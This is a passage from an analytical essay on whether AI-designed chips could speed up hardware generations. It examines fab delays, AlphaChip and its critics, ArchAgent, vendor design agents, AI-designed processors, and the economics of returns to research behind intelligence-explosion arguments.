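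These limits apply if the designers wait for each computer before designing the next. In the half-year example, designers working at eight times human speed would finish a design in about ten weeks. They could complete two more while the factory made the first, sending each to the factory as soon as it was ready. New computers could then arrive less than six months apart, and the pace could rise more than fourfold. There would still be no finite end date, because the designers get faster only when a new computer arrives, and they can finish only a limited number of designs during each wait.

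Working ahead like this is risky because each new design builds on earlier designs that nobody has tested as physical chips. A mistake in the first could reappear in the next two, and the factory would have to make all three again. With first-silicon success at 5 percent, that would happen often. How far the machines could work ahead depends on how much they can learn about a chip without making it.

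### Do machines have to wait for experiments?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve the world's problems. He argues that an artificial intelligence has to run experiments, build prototypes and deal with failures before it gets results, and that the speed of physical processes will often limit how fast it can do this. Kelly hopes that discovery will speed up significantly, but he doesn't expect instant discoveries in the year a smarter-than-human machine appears. He thinks human immortality, for example, would take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

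Chip design is a less convincing example of this than medicine. Engineers build circuits from parts whose behavior they have already measured, so they can simulate a circuit far more accurately than anyone can simulate an aging body. Process technology is closer to Kelly's example because it needs experiments with real materials. By July 2026, about two years before planned volume production on its A14 process, TSMC had made test chips and measured how many of their memory circuits worked. The company also builds its newest factories in Taiwan because the factories' engineers need to work closely with its researchers. Those engineers are still learning about a process after production begins.

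One reply to Kelly is that machines could replace many experiments with simulations. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar point in the 1998 discussion collected by Finney and colleagues. He thought progress might look almost vertical because people were building devices that could run simulations faster than a human brain could. Hal Finney added that the simulations could also be larger and more realistic. Hanson objected that processors had become enormously faster over the previous century without speeding up progress much. Finney suggested that there might not yet be enough computing power to make a difference.

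For a chip, better simulation would mainly reduce the number of repeat tape-outs. In the half-year example, a machine that always got the design right the first time would keep the delay from growing from six months to a year, but it would still need the first pass through the factory. Simulation could also rule out poor recipes for a new process before anyone tried them, but a model of a new material is only as good as the measurements behind it, which somebody has to take first.

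Engineers can test a chip design before the factory makes it by using a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip they can rewire to imitate the new one by loading instructions into it. Siemens (2026) announced that its FPGA system had let the chip company Nvidia run trillions of cycles of an unfinished design in days. A cycle is one tick of a chip's internal clock. A finished chip that runs at two billion cycles per second completes a trillion in a little over eight minutes, so days of testing may cover less than an hour of normal use. That is still enough to run large programs and find faults that shorter tests would miss. Programmers can also start adapting their software months before the chip arrives, which shortens the installation stage.

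Machines could themselves run on FPGAs. They could then redesign their own circuits without a factory, which would cut the fixed delay to hours. But an FPGA usually runs a circuit more slowly, and uses more silicon for it, than a chip made for the purpose. The machines could also improve only as far as their existing silicon allowed. Improving their software would also avoid the factory, without making their circuits slower or larger.

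Parallel experiments could shorten the development of a new process, whereas neither kind of testing helps much. At 120 days per pass, a team that follows its wafers through the whole process can complete about three rounds a year, so ten successive rounds take more than three years. If engineers test twenty recipes side by side instead of one at a time, they may need far fewer rounds. Engineers already run some experiments in parallel, and they often run only the steps they are changing. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. It also takes up factory capacity, which TSMC says is very tight.

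Better planning could reduce the number of rounds further. A machine that had studied every earlier test could choose the next one to settle as many questions as possible, and might avoid experiments that a human team would have wasted months on. This seems to me the most plausible way for intelligence to shorten the five to seven years it takes to develop a process such as A14, although it would not speed up the wafers in any one round.

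Faster factory work would do that. Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for machines, according to EmbeddedRelated, so much of the 120 days is waiting rather than physical or chemical processing. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait equals the processing time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the machine is busy. If the machine is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is nine times the processing time; at 50 percent, the two are equal. AI could reduce the waiting by scheduling wafers better and predicting equipment breakdowns. A factory owner could also buy more machines and leave them idle more often, but that would make every chip more expensive.

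Rapidus hopes to save time by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. Its 15-day figure is for urgent orders, which typically go ahead of other customers' wafers and make those wait longer. The machines' own chips could get this priority as long as there were few of them, since a factory can't put every order first. If Rapidus achieved 15 days, and assembly and testing took another four weeks, ten doublings in the illustrative example would take a little over four years. For the tenth, the machines would design the chip in about a day and then wait six weeks for it.

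## How much of chip design can AI do today?

A machine that designs its own successor has to do every job before tape-out, including deciding what the new chip is for. AI systems now contribute to most of those jobs. They have designed small processors on their own, from written specification to finished layout. For the advanced chips that companies manufacture, people still choose the architecture and approve the results, and AI does some of the work in between.

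Nearly all the measurements come from the organizations that built the systems. Outside researchers have looked most closely at AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out chips, and they got much weaker results than its inventors did.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

A section of a modern processor may contain hundreds of macros, which are large blocks, mostly of memory. Tens of thousands to millions of tiny logic gates go around them. Macros with many connections between them should be close together, because long wires slow signals down and waste power. But packing everything too tightly leaves no room for the wires.

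*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that learns to place macros through reinforcement learning. Such a program tries many sequences of actions, gets a score for each, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

The program first divides the chip area into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns in the early experiments. It sorts the macros from largest to smallest so that the big ones don't run out of room. For each macro, a neural network takes in a description of the circuit, the positions already chosen and the grid cells still available, and picks a cell. After the macros are placed, a simpler method places the logic gates in clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull linked parts together, and it pushes overlapping parts apart. The program then scores the layout and uses the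 score to adjust the network.

The score is based on an estimate of wire length. For each set of points that a wire has to connect, the program finds the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width to its height:

estimated length = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

It adds up these lengths for the whole circuit and combines the total with a measure of congestion, which rises when too many wires need the same space. A lower result earns a higher reward. This is only a rough guide to quality, but it has to be quick to calculate because the network needs hundreds of thousands of examples. Commercial software takes many hours, and sometimes more than a day, to evaluate one layout properly.

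Older placement software starts from scratch on every chip, whereas AlphaChip can train on other blocks first. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without this training to approach the layout quality it could reach in six hours with it.

The research became famous in 2021, when *Nature* published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. In it, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues claimed that their method, AlphaChip, could do in under six hours a job that took engineers months. Google also used AlphaChip's layouts in its AI processors, known as TPUs. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists ten in the TPU v5e, fifteen in the v5p and twenty-five in Trillium, which Google sent for manufacture in 2020, 2021 and 2022 respectively. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens up AlphaChip* reports that the v5e layouts needed 3.2 percent less wire than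 those of human experts.

People did the rest of the work on these processors with other software. They chose the architecture, wrote the logic, completed the layout and decided whether to accept what AlphaChip produced. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts were scoring better than human ones.

### Does AlphaChip beat older methods?

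Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman". Several specialists in chip layout think that older methods are better.

The chip-design researcher Igor Markov criticized AlphaChip in the magazine of the main professional society for computing. His article, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), argued that AlphaChip was slower than commercial software and simulated annealing, and produced worse results than either of them or human designers. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. It also accepts some changes for the worse, but fewer as the run goes on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre layout.

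Markov had three main complaints about the *Nature* paper. It gave results for only five blocks of Google's processors, which nobody outside Google could inspect. It didn't report how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried. The six hours didn't include the time AlphaChip spent training on twenty other blocks. He also noted that the "days or weeks" in the comparison might include time when engineers were changing the design or waiting.

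Neither side is neutral. Goldie and Mirhoseini invented the method. They point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose that he had helped write one of the two studies he was reviewing. Andrew Kahng, who led the other study, is senior author of a rival placement program.

Markov also repeated allegations of fraud from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny them, citing a court declaration in which a Google investigator reported that the employee had admitted having no evidence. *Nature* investigated the concerns about the paper and in 2024 published an addendum by its authors, but did not retract the paper.

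The technical part of their reply was stronger. They said that Kahng's group had not pre-trained AlphaChip, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never been trained on a game of Go. They also said the group had used a twentieth as many data-collecting processes and half as many graphics processors as the original work, stopped training too early, and tested on designs for old manufacturing processes.

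Kahng's group then repeated the tests using the trained network that Google had released in 2024. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, heavily revised in 2025) reports the results. The group doubled the recommended amount of further training, added designs for a 7-nanometer process, and tested three open-source processor designs in each of three manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing needed less wire than the trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine tests, but AlphaChip did better on timing in more than half. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six tests.

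AlphaChip used far more computing time than the other methods. For one four-core processor, it ran for 64 hours on eight graphics processors and hundreds of processor threads. Simulated annealing took 11 hours on 80 threads, and a commercial program took about 20 minutes on eight threads. AlphaChip would have been faster on Google's equipment, but probably still slower than both. The human experts took less than 12 hours per design.

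The retest also found a problem with the score. In these tests, AlphaChip had to minimize the following cost, with density at half its default weight, as Google engineers had advised:

cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Cheng and colleagues measured how well the score predicted the quality of the finished design for thirty layouts that had scored well. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.40 for final wire length and less than 0.1 for both measures of timing. Among good layouts, then, the score predicts very poorly which one will run fastest. Goldie and colleagues had already responded to similar figures from the earlier tests by pointing out, correctly, that machine learning often works with weak proxies.

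Other researchers can rerun the retest, so it is better evidence than the original claims about whether AlphaChip beats older methods. It doesn't settle how well AlphaChip works inside Google. In a 2020 internal comparison, engineers ranked layouts of twenty TPU blocks without knowing which method had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google trains AlphaChip on TPU blocks, so it may do well on similar blocks but poorly on unfamiliar processors. Google's continued use of AlphaChip shows at least that the layouts are good enough to manufacture. But as of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders.

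Macro placement was never likely to determine how long a chip project takes. If commercial software can place the macros of a four-core processor in 20 minutes, a better machine-learning system saves almost no time, though a better layout can still make the chip faster or more efficient.

### Can AI invent better architecture?

Architecture is harder to automate because someone has to think of a new mechanism before a program can optimize it. A system called ArchAgent has begun to automate this work for one small part of a processor.

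A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to need again. When it is full, the processor has to discard something to make room, and if it later needs what it discarded, it has to wait for slower memory. Engineers have competed for years to find better rules for what to discard.

ArchAgent's language model writes new rules as computer programs. It runs on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind framework that repeatedly generates programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. According to *ArchAgent v2* (2026), the researchers told the first version's model to act as an expert computer architect, showed it the code that a rule had to fit into, and set a storage limit, such as 48 kilobytes. A simulator then ran every proposed rule on recordings of real programs and measured how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. The second version applies the method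 to data prefetching, which means loading data before a program needs it.

*ArchAgent* (2026) reports that the first version improved on the best existing rule by 5.3 percent after two days, tested on recordings of Google's programs running on several processor cores. On a single-core benchmark that researchers had worked on for much longer, a gain of 0.9 percent took 18 days. The paper estimates that this was three to five times faster than people had developed the earlier rules.

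These are small steps compared with the doublings in the speed explosion. Doubling a processor's speed would take more than 13 gains of 5.3 percent, or more than 77 gains of 0.9 percent, and they could not all come from the cache. Still, 5.3 percent is a good result for two days of work. A new manufacturing process takes TSMC years to develop and makes chips 10 to 15 percent faster.

The result was a simulated rule rather than a circuit, so engineers would still have to build and verify the hardware. *ArchAgent* says that researchers need faster and more accurate simulators. A search program can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors, just as AlphaChip can improve its score without improving the chip.

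In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Sagar Karandikar, one of the Berkeley researchers behind ArchAgent, said there was "still a lot of human guidance". People came up with ideas and steered the model, which worked out the details. They had also decided that cache rules were worth improving and chosen which programs should count in the test.

Markov raised the same issue in that article. He said that if engineers ask a model for the best chip for AI without defining "best" precisely, it will produce something, but it may not be what they wanted. The definition is a single number for a cache rule, but for a whole processor it has to cover speed, power, cost and the programs that customers will be running in several years.

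ArchAgent suggests adjusting a rule to a particular mix of programs after the processor leaves the factory, and reports a gain of 2.4 percent on the single-core benchmark. This may be the paper's most interesting result for the speed explosion, because once manufacturers made the rule adjustable, further improvements to it would not require new chips.

### Writing and checking the logic

Language models are better suited to logic design because most of the work is writing and debugging code. Companies now sell agents for this work, which are language models that can run software tools and act on the results. An agent reads the specification, writes the logic and some tests, runs a simulation, looks at the errors and tries again.

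Three companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, dominate the market for chip-design software. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) compares their agents and notes that they all rely on conventional software to check a model's proposals. These checks catch many of the model's mistakes, but they work less well if the same agent writes both the logic and the tests, because an agent that misreads the specification may make the same mistake in both.

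Cadence and Synopsys both rate their agents on autonomy scales that go up to Level 5. Cadence's Level 1 is software that optimizes an existing design, Level 2 is chat assistants, and Level 3 is models that can reason about complex problems. At Level 4, agents carry out whole sequences of tasks. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Cadence defines as taking a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention".

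Synopsys's scale begins with a single agent doing a single step. At higher levels, several agents work together on more complicated jobs, and at the top, Level 5, agents learn from experience and make decisions independently. Synopsys insists that human engineers must always be involved, so even Level 5 agents are not meant to work unsupervised.

Cadence announced in June 2026 that its agent had reached Level 5, or full autonomy. Rob Knoth, one of its directors, told Tom's Hardware that the demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the technology was at an advanced Level 4. Synopsys claimed Level 4 in March for turning specifications into logic code, and now claims Level 5 for agents that work on long tasks. The companies assess themselves, and there is no common standard. Cadence's definition of Level 5 also ends at verification, before most of the layout work begins.

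Their claims about speed are just as hard to compare. This table shows some of the figures that Tom's Hardware collected.

| Claimed improvement | Work measured | Compared with | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 times faster (Synopsys) | Getting to validated logic | Synopsys's own software without agents | Synopsys |
| Over 40 times faster (Cadence) | One round of verification at Nvidia | A typical round of five weeks | Not stated |
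| About 10 times "in some areas" (Altera, using Cadence's agent) | Effort spent on verification | Not stated | Altera, in a Cadence announcement |
| 2 times faster, up to 5 in some cases (Synopsys) | Specification to verified logic | A team taking four to six months | Synopsys |
| 10 to 30 percent more productive (Fujitsu, using Synopsys's agent) | Writing logic code | Not stated | Fujitsu, in a Synopsys announcement |

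"Up to 50 times" is the best case, while "10 to 30 percent" is a range one customer saw. The companies also measured different jobs. Cadence's figure is for a single round of verification, and a project goes through many. If the agents cut a round from five weeks to a day but engineers then need three weeks to decide what to do about the results, the project speeds up by much less than 40 times.

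Synopsys's more modest figure is more useful for estimating the length of a hardware generation, because it covers a larger part of the process. Doubling the speed of a job that takes four to six months saves two to three months, which is useful but small compared with a design project that may last two to three years.

These figures don't measure whether the finished chip works. In the Siemens EDA survey, first-silicon success fell to 5 percent in 2026, while verification agents were coming onto the market. Many of those chips must have gone through verification before the newest agents existed, so the survey doesn't show that agents make verification worse. A better test will be whether the rate recovers once companies have used the agents for a full project.

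### From logic to layout

Speeding up the agent helps less in the design stages after verification, because the agent has to wait for other software. Knoth said that some layout tools take days or weeks to finish a run. A model that ran ten times faster would not shorten those runs. A faster computer would, but as with verification, larger chips would use up some of the gain.

Companies have used AI for longer at this stage than in logic design. In 2020, Synopsys introduced DSO.ai, which searches for better combinations of layout settings. According to the Tom's Hardware article on AI in narrow areas, customers have completed more than 100 production tape-outs with it, and have reported tripling their productivity and cutting power use by up to 25 percent. Engineers still define the goals and limits of each search. The customers' chips reached production, but "up to 25 percent" is again the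 best case, and is given without any measure of how good the design was beforehand.

Some gains are much less dramatic. Although Markov has criticized AlphaChip, he thinks AI is useful for converting engineers' informal instructions into something that design software can use. For example, he said a job on the metal network that carries power across a chip now takes a couple of hours instead of a couple of days, though somebody still has to check the result. He is more enthusiastic about agents that supervise the whole process and detect early when a run is going to fail.

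Nvidia trains its own models on its logic code and internal documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Software vendors don't have access to Nvidia's designs, so Nvidia has an advantage in automating its engineers' work. Nvidia distinguishes this kind of automation from autonomous chip design.

### Has AI designed a whole chip?

Three recent projects have gone furthest in using AI to design chips, each in a different way. AI has designed a simple processor, which nobody has manufactured, but it can't yet design an advanced chip.

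| Design | What it is | Time | What people did | Manufactured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore (Verkor) | A small, simple processor | 12 hours | Wrote 219 words of requirements | No, the result is a layout file |
| Redwood (Architect Labs) | An AI processor that runs models with over a billion parameters | Less than two weeks | Two architects wrote the specification | No, it runs on an FPGA |
| Jalapeño (OpenAI) | A full AI processor | Nine months to tape-out | Designed the architecture and worked with AI on the rest | Yes |

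VerCore, a processor designed by an AI agent, is the most complete example of automation. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a short list of requirements. The agent wrote the logic, created tests, fixed errors and used layout software until the signals arrived on time. It produced several versions of the processor, with a speed of 1.48 gigahertz. As far as Krishna and colleagues know, no autonomous agent had previously taken a complete processor from specification to layout.

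The processor is modest, performing about as well on a standard test as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Its layout is 70 micrometers on each side, so a large AI processor has roughly a hundred thousand times the area. It uses RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions that many open-source designs follow. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges the objection that the language models may have seen such designs during training. If so, the agent may have partly reconstructed a familiar processor. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) also uses agents to design RISC-V processors, and tests them on rewirable chips.

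*Design Conductor 2.0* also reports that the first version reasoned poorly about architecture, did not understand timing well, and needed a very precise specification. These are serious limits for a machine that is supposed to design better hardware than anyone has before. Verkor gave the new version a harder task, designing an accelerator for a recent method of compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it writes. The agent worked for about 80 hours, and Verkor says it showed architectural judgment. There are probably far fewer such designs to copy, which makes this a better test than the processor, but Verkor is again judging its own product.

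In August 2026, Architect Labs made the larger claim that its AI had written and verified Redwood's logic and produced its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. AI also helped with the software that lets other programs use the processor. Running real AI models on an FPGA is good evidence that the logic works, but much weaker evidence of how a manufactured version would perform.

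Architect Labs claims that Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. But this compares a projection for a Samsung manufacturing process with a product that customers can buy and measure. Redwood still has to get through detailed layout, manufacturing and testing.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip did reach the factory. OpenAI says AI helped explore design options, verify the chip and improve its arithmetic circuits, but it hasn't said that AI invented the architecture. Tom's Hardware considers Jalapeño probably the strongest example so far of AI helping to design a physical chip, even though AI worked less independently than in the other two projects.

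OpenAI reports that AI improved one multiplier circuit by 56 percent over a human design, a circuit that combines products by 21 percent, and an adding circuit by 10 percent. The units that contain such circuits improved less. The matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic in an AI processor, shrank by 10 percent, and another group of arithmetic units by 8 percent. These percentages may not all measure the same thing, but gains tend to be smaller at the level of the whole chip because each circuit is a small part of it.

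Nine months is quick compared with the usual two to three years. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to AI unless they know how long the same team would have taken without it. Design time also depends on the chip's complexity, the number of engineers, and how much the team reuses existing circuits. OpenAI may also have started counting later than other companies do.

Suppose, generously, that AI halved the design time. In the earlier example, with 18 months of design and six months of fixed delay, a generation would then take 15 months instead of 24, so hardware would arrive 1.6 times as fast. This single gain would be a major change for the industry, but an acceleration would start only if the next generation brought a further gain.

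### A company that wants to close the loop

Mirhoseini and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, wanted from the beginning to use AI to improve the chips that run AI. They wrote in 2020 that chips took years to design, so engineers had to guess what AI models would look like two to five years later. They hoped AI would shorten the process, and that better hardware and better AI would speed each other up.

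Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to pursue this goal. *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes their plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs more powerful chips in less time so that AI itself improves faster. Sequoia says any company could then get a custom chip without having its own designers.

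Sequoia's page cites AlphaChip as evidence, which produced curved and ring-shaped arrangements of blocks that human engineers would not have tried. AlphaChip is a real achievement by Ricursive's founders, but they built it at Google, and it only places blocks. To close the loop, Ricursive's AI would also have to choose an architecture, write and verify the logic, and produce a chip that AI developers would prefer to the one they already have.

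## Would each generation come faster than the last?

The four-year timetable assumes that every doubling of computing speed takes the same amount of design work. Hanson suggested in 1996 that the difficulty of further improvements might grow faster than the improvers' ability, and Yudkowsky answered him by assuming that Moore's law would never get harder to sustain.

They had no measurements, but economists have since estimated how much harder it became to improve chips between 1971 and 2014. Hanson was right that each doubling can take more work than the last. But the work grew slowly enough that if the machines doing it had doubled in speed each time, each doubling would still have come sooner than the one before. Recent progress in manufacturing looks much less favorable to this kind of acceleration.

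### How fast can the work grow?

Economists describe the difficulty of research with a number called the returns to research, or r. It is how many times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2 and an industry has put in a million researcher-years so far, another million would double the total and make its product four times as good.

If r stays constant, and we measure both quantities as multiples of their starting values, then:

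performance = (cumulative effort)^r

Performance therefore doubles when cumulative effort rises by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If machines do all the research and run on the computers they design, they also work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in speed gives the time for each doubling as a multiple of the time for the last:

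time ratio = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 2,046 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 20 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 6.6 years |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 0.57 times | 4.7 years |
| Infinite | The same | 0.5 times | 4 years |

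The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Hanson worried, in effect, that r might be below 1. Progress would then continue, and people could still speed it up by buying more machines to do the research, but the machines' own improvements would not be enough to keep up the pace.

No finite value of r gives Yudkowsky's exact halving, because the returns to research would have to keep rising forever. In his series, the machines get ten doublings from the first twenty subjective years of work and ten more from the next twenty. Those second twenty years double their cumulative effort, so r is 10 for that period. The next forty years would double their cumulative effort again and bring twenty more doublings, so r would be 20.

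The timetable would also be much longer than four years if r were only slightly above 1. At r = 1.1, each doubling takes 94 percent as long as the one before, and the whole series takes about 33 years.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the problem to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if it leads to more than one. He called the corresponding outcomes for machine intelligence a "fizzle", a "combustion", in which growth stays roughly exponential, and an "explosion". He wasn't arguing that intelligence behaves like uranium. The physicist Enrico Fermi could calculate when his reactor would start to sustain itself, but Yudkowsky thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to do the same for AI, though chips, at least, have a historical record.

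### The research behind Moore's law

In 1998, Hanson asked whether anyone had figures on the number of hardware researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated the number from the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, which also research many other things, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors. They divided the total by the average income of university-educated American men to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

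By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. The journal version of *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020) also reports a more than 18-fold rise. Hanson had suspected something like this.

The figure depends on which spending counts. Other ways of adding up the industry's research give increases of 8 to 26 times. For Intel alone, the increase is about 350 times, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

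An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of effort. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. This estimate would be about 7 if effort rose 8-fold and 4.6 if it rose 26-fold. Even the Intel figure gives about 2.5.

These are yearly figures, but r is defined by cumulative effort. Yearly and cumulative effort rise at the same rate if research has been growing steadily for a long time, but the semiconductor industry was young in 1971. If it had done only half as much earlier work as steady growth implies, cumulative effort rose about 35-fold instead of 18-fold, and r was about 4.2, which is still far above 1.

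With r at 5, each doubling takes about 15 percent more work than the last, so each generation would take slightly more than half as long as the one before. On the timetable's other assumptions, the infinite series of generations would take 4.7 years instead of four. A rise in difficulty that required 18 times as many researchers would delay the machines by only about eight months.

Bloom and colleagues' paper is famous for showing that ideas are getting harder to find, but "harder" refers to percentage growth. They suggest that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Each researcher in 2014 contributed far less to the percentage growth rate than one in 1971, but the percentage applied to chips with about three million times as many transistors. In absolute terms, each researcher therefore added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip per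 year.

Bloom and colleagues also found that diminishing returns were much milder in semiconductors than in the economy as a whole. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly because demand for better chips led companies to increase research so fast. For the whole US economy, r is only about 0.3. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r at 0.83 for a leading chess program, though the true value could be above 1. Chips have been an unusually good field for research, so an argument based on their history may not apply to other technologies.

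### Would the old returns apply to machines?

Bloom and colleagues measured the number of transistors on a chip, but the speed explosion depends on how fast the machines do research, and twice as many transistors may not double that speed. With r at 5, each doubling takes 15 percent more work than the last, so the intervals still shrink as long as each doubling makes the machines' research more than 15 percent faster. If each doubling made research 50 percent faster, the infinite series of doublings would take about eight and a half years. If the gain were only 10 percent, each doubling would take longer than the last.

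The 18-fold rise also includes laboratory equipment, materials and experiments, because research budgets pay for these as well as people. The historical r is therefore the return to increasing all of them together, whereas a faster machine directly increases only the thinking. If thought can partly replace experiments, the machines' research would speed up by less than their thinking does, but perhaps by more than the necessary 15 percent. If each improvement needs a fixed number of slow experiments, research would stop speeding up once the thinking was fast enough, just as factory time limits a hardware generation.

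The record understates the benefit of faster machines, because the industry increased its research largely by adding people and money, and people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. *Sustained Strong Recursion* makes the same point, that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. A small team running a hundred times as fast would avoid much of this problem, because it could see each result before choosing what to try next.

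To test how much duplication could matter, Bloom and colleagues assumed that doubling the research effort raises its output by only about 68 percent. Less of the decline in productivity then comes from ideas becoming harder to find. A team of fixed size would need about 11 percent more work for each doubling, rather than 15 percent, and the series would take about four and a half years.

The more serious doubt is whether r is still anywhere near 5. TSMC expects a gain in circuitry of close to 20 percent from its A14 process, which is only 6 or 7 percent a year, compared with about 35 percent a year in Bloom and colleagues' calculation. Their spending figures end in 2014, but if effort has kept growing at nearly 7 percent a year, r for this step is only about 1. At that value, doublings no longer come faster, even if the machines do all the research and never wait for a factory.

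This is a rough calculation from one company's forecast for one process, and chips also improve through better design. Manufacturers can also put more transistors in a computer by using more silicon, though this costs money and doesn't necessarily make any one machine faster. But a new round of machine-led research would start from today's technology, after people have used the easier improvements of the past fifty years. The recent figure is probably a better guide to the next few generations than the average since 1971.

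### Engineers with computers, and engineers as computers

If r was about 5 for so long, and engineers were using ever faster computers, why didn't the doublings speed up? Yudkowsky's 2008 thought experiment about Intel suggests that faster computers helped the engineers only slightly. He guessed that computers from 2018 would have cut the doubling time from 18 months to about 17, and that computers from 1998 would have raised it to about 19.

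At that rate, there are six or seven doublings in ten years. By his guess, each doubling of the engineers' computers therefore made research less than 1 percent faster, far less than the 15 percent needed to offset the extra work. Chipmakers kept up the pace by spending more on research.

One reader of *Sustained Strong Recursion* objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could connect many old computers for a small part of its budget, though he had no inside knowledge of Intel and invited its employees to correct him. Another reader thought the real difficulty was getting smaller circuits to work reliably. This view supports Yudkowsky's guess about better office computers, but it weakens the case for the speed explosion, since a very fast engineer would also have to wait for test circuits.

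Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers themselves were software running on the chips they made. If y is the subjective time they have spent on research, and Moore's law makes computer speed grow exponentially with it, then subjective time passes at this rate, with suitable units:

dy/dt = e^y

A faster computer helps a human engineer with certain tasks, but it speeds up everything done by an engineer that is itself software. Giving these AI engineers chips from six doublings in the future would make their progress 64 times as fast by the calendar, though they would notice no change in their own work. If y is the natural logarithm of computing speed, this feedback can be modeled as dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which becomes infinite at a finite time C.

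The exponential in this equation again assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If speed instead grows as y^r, the equation becomes dy/dt = y^r. This is the growth equation Sandberg discusses, with r in place of φ, so it has a finite end date only if r is greater than 1.

The example also requires much more than faster software engineers. Yudkowsky ran the whole economy on the new chips, including the customers and investors, and supposed that robots would get faster at the same rate. He called it "not the tiniest bit realistic" and meant it only to show how strong the feedback could be. Hanson objected in the comments that the model left out things that even the simplest economic growth models include. He added that a loop of mutually reinforcing improvements need not accelerate, and Yudkowsky agreed that not every such loop accelerates.

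AI systems that help human engineers today fall between the two cases. They do more of the work than an ordinary computer does, but a faster chip does little to speed up the parts that people still do. Any acceleration from faster hardware would therefore become much stronger as people's share of the work approached zero.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that none of this gives us good reason to expect an explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) is mainly about machines becoming vastly more intelligent, not just faster. He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because many trends accelerate for a while and then flatten out, as world population growth did.

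He is right that supporters of the idea have to provide the evidence. The high historical r for chips is some evidence that hardware improvement could accelerate, but it comes from a period when people did the research, and it is only weak evidence about intelligence.

Thorstad also relies on Bloom and colleagues' finding that research gets harder. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from whoever is working on it. Even a small increase in difficulty becomes very large after many rounds of improvement.

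The trouble with this argument is that the machines' speed also increases in every round. With r at 5, after twenty doublings the next one would take 16 times as much work as the first, but the machines would be about a million times as fast. Rising difficulty prevents acceleration only if it outpaces the machines' improvement. Thorstad's argument would be much stronger if r were near or below 1, and recent manufacturing progress makes such a value plausible.

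Another reply is that research effort could grow enough to make up for poor returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that fitting a century of general technological progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. In its conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches people. But that scenario is a forecast, and the increase is in cognitive work, which would not bring a proportional increase in the factories needed to test the results.

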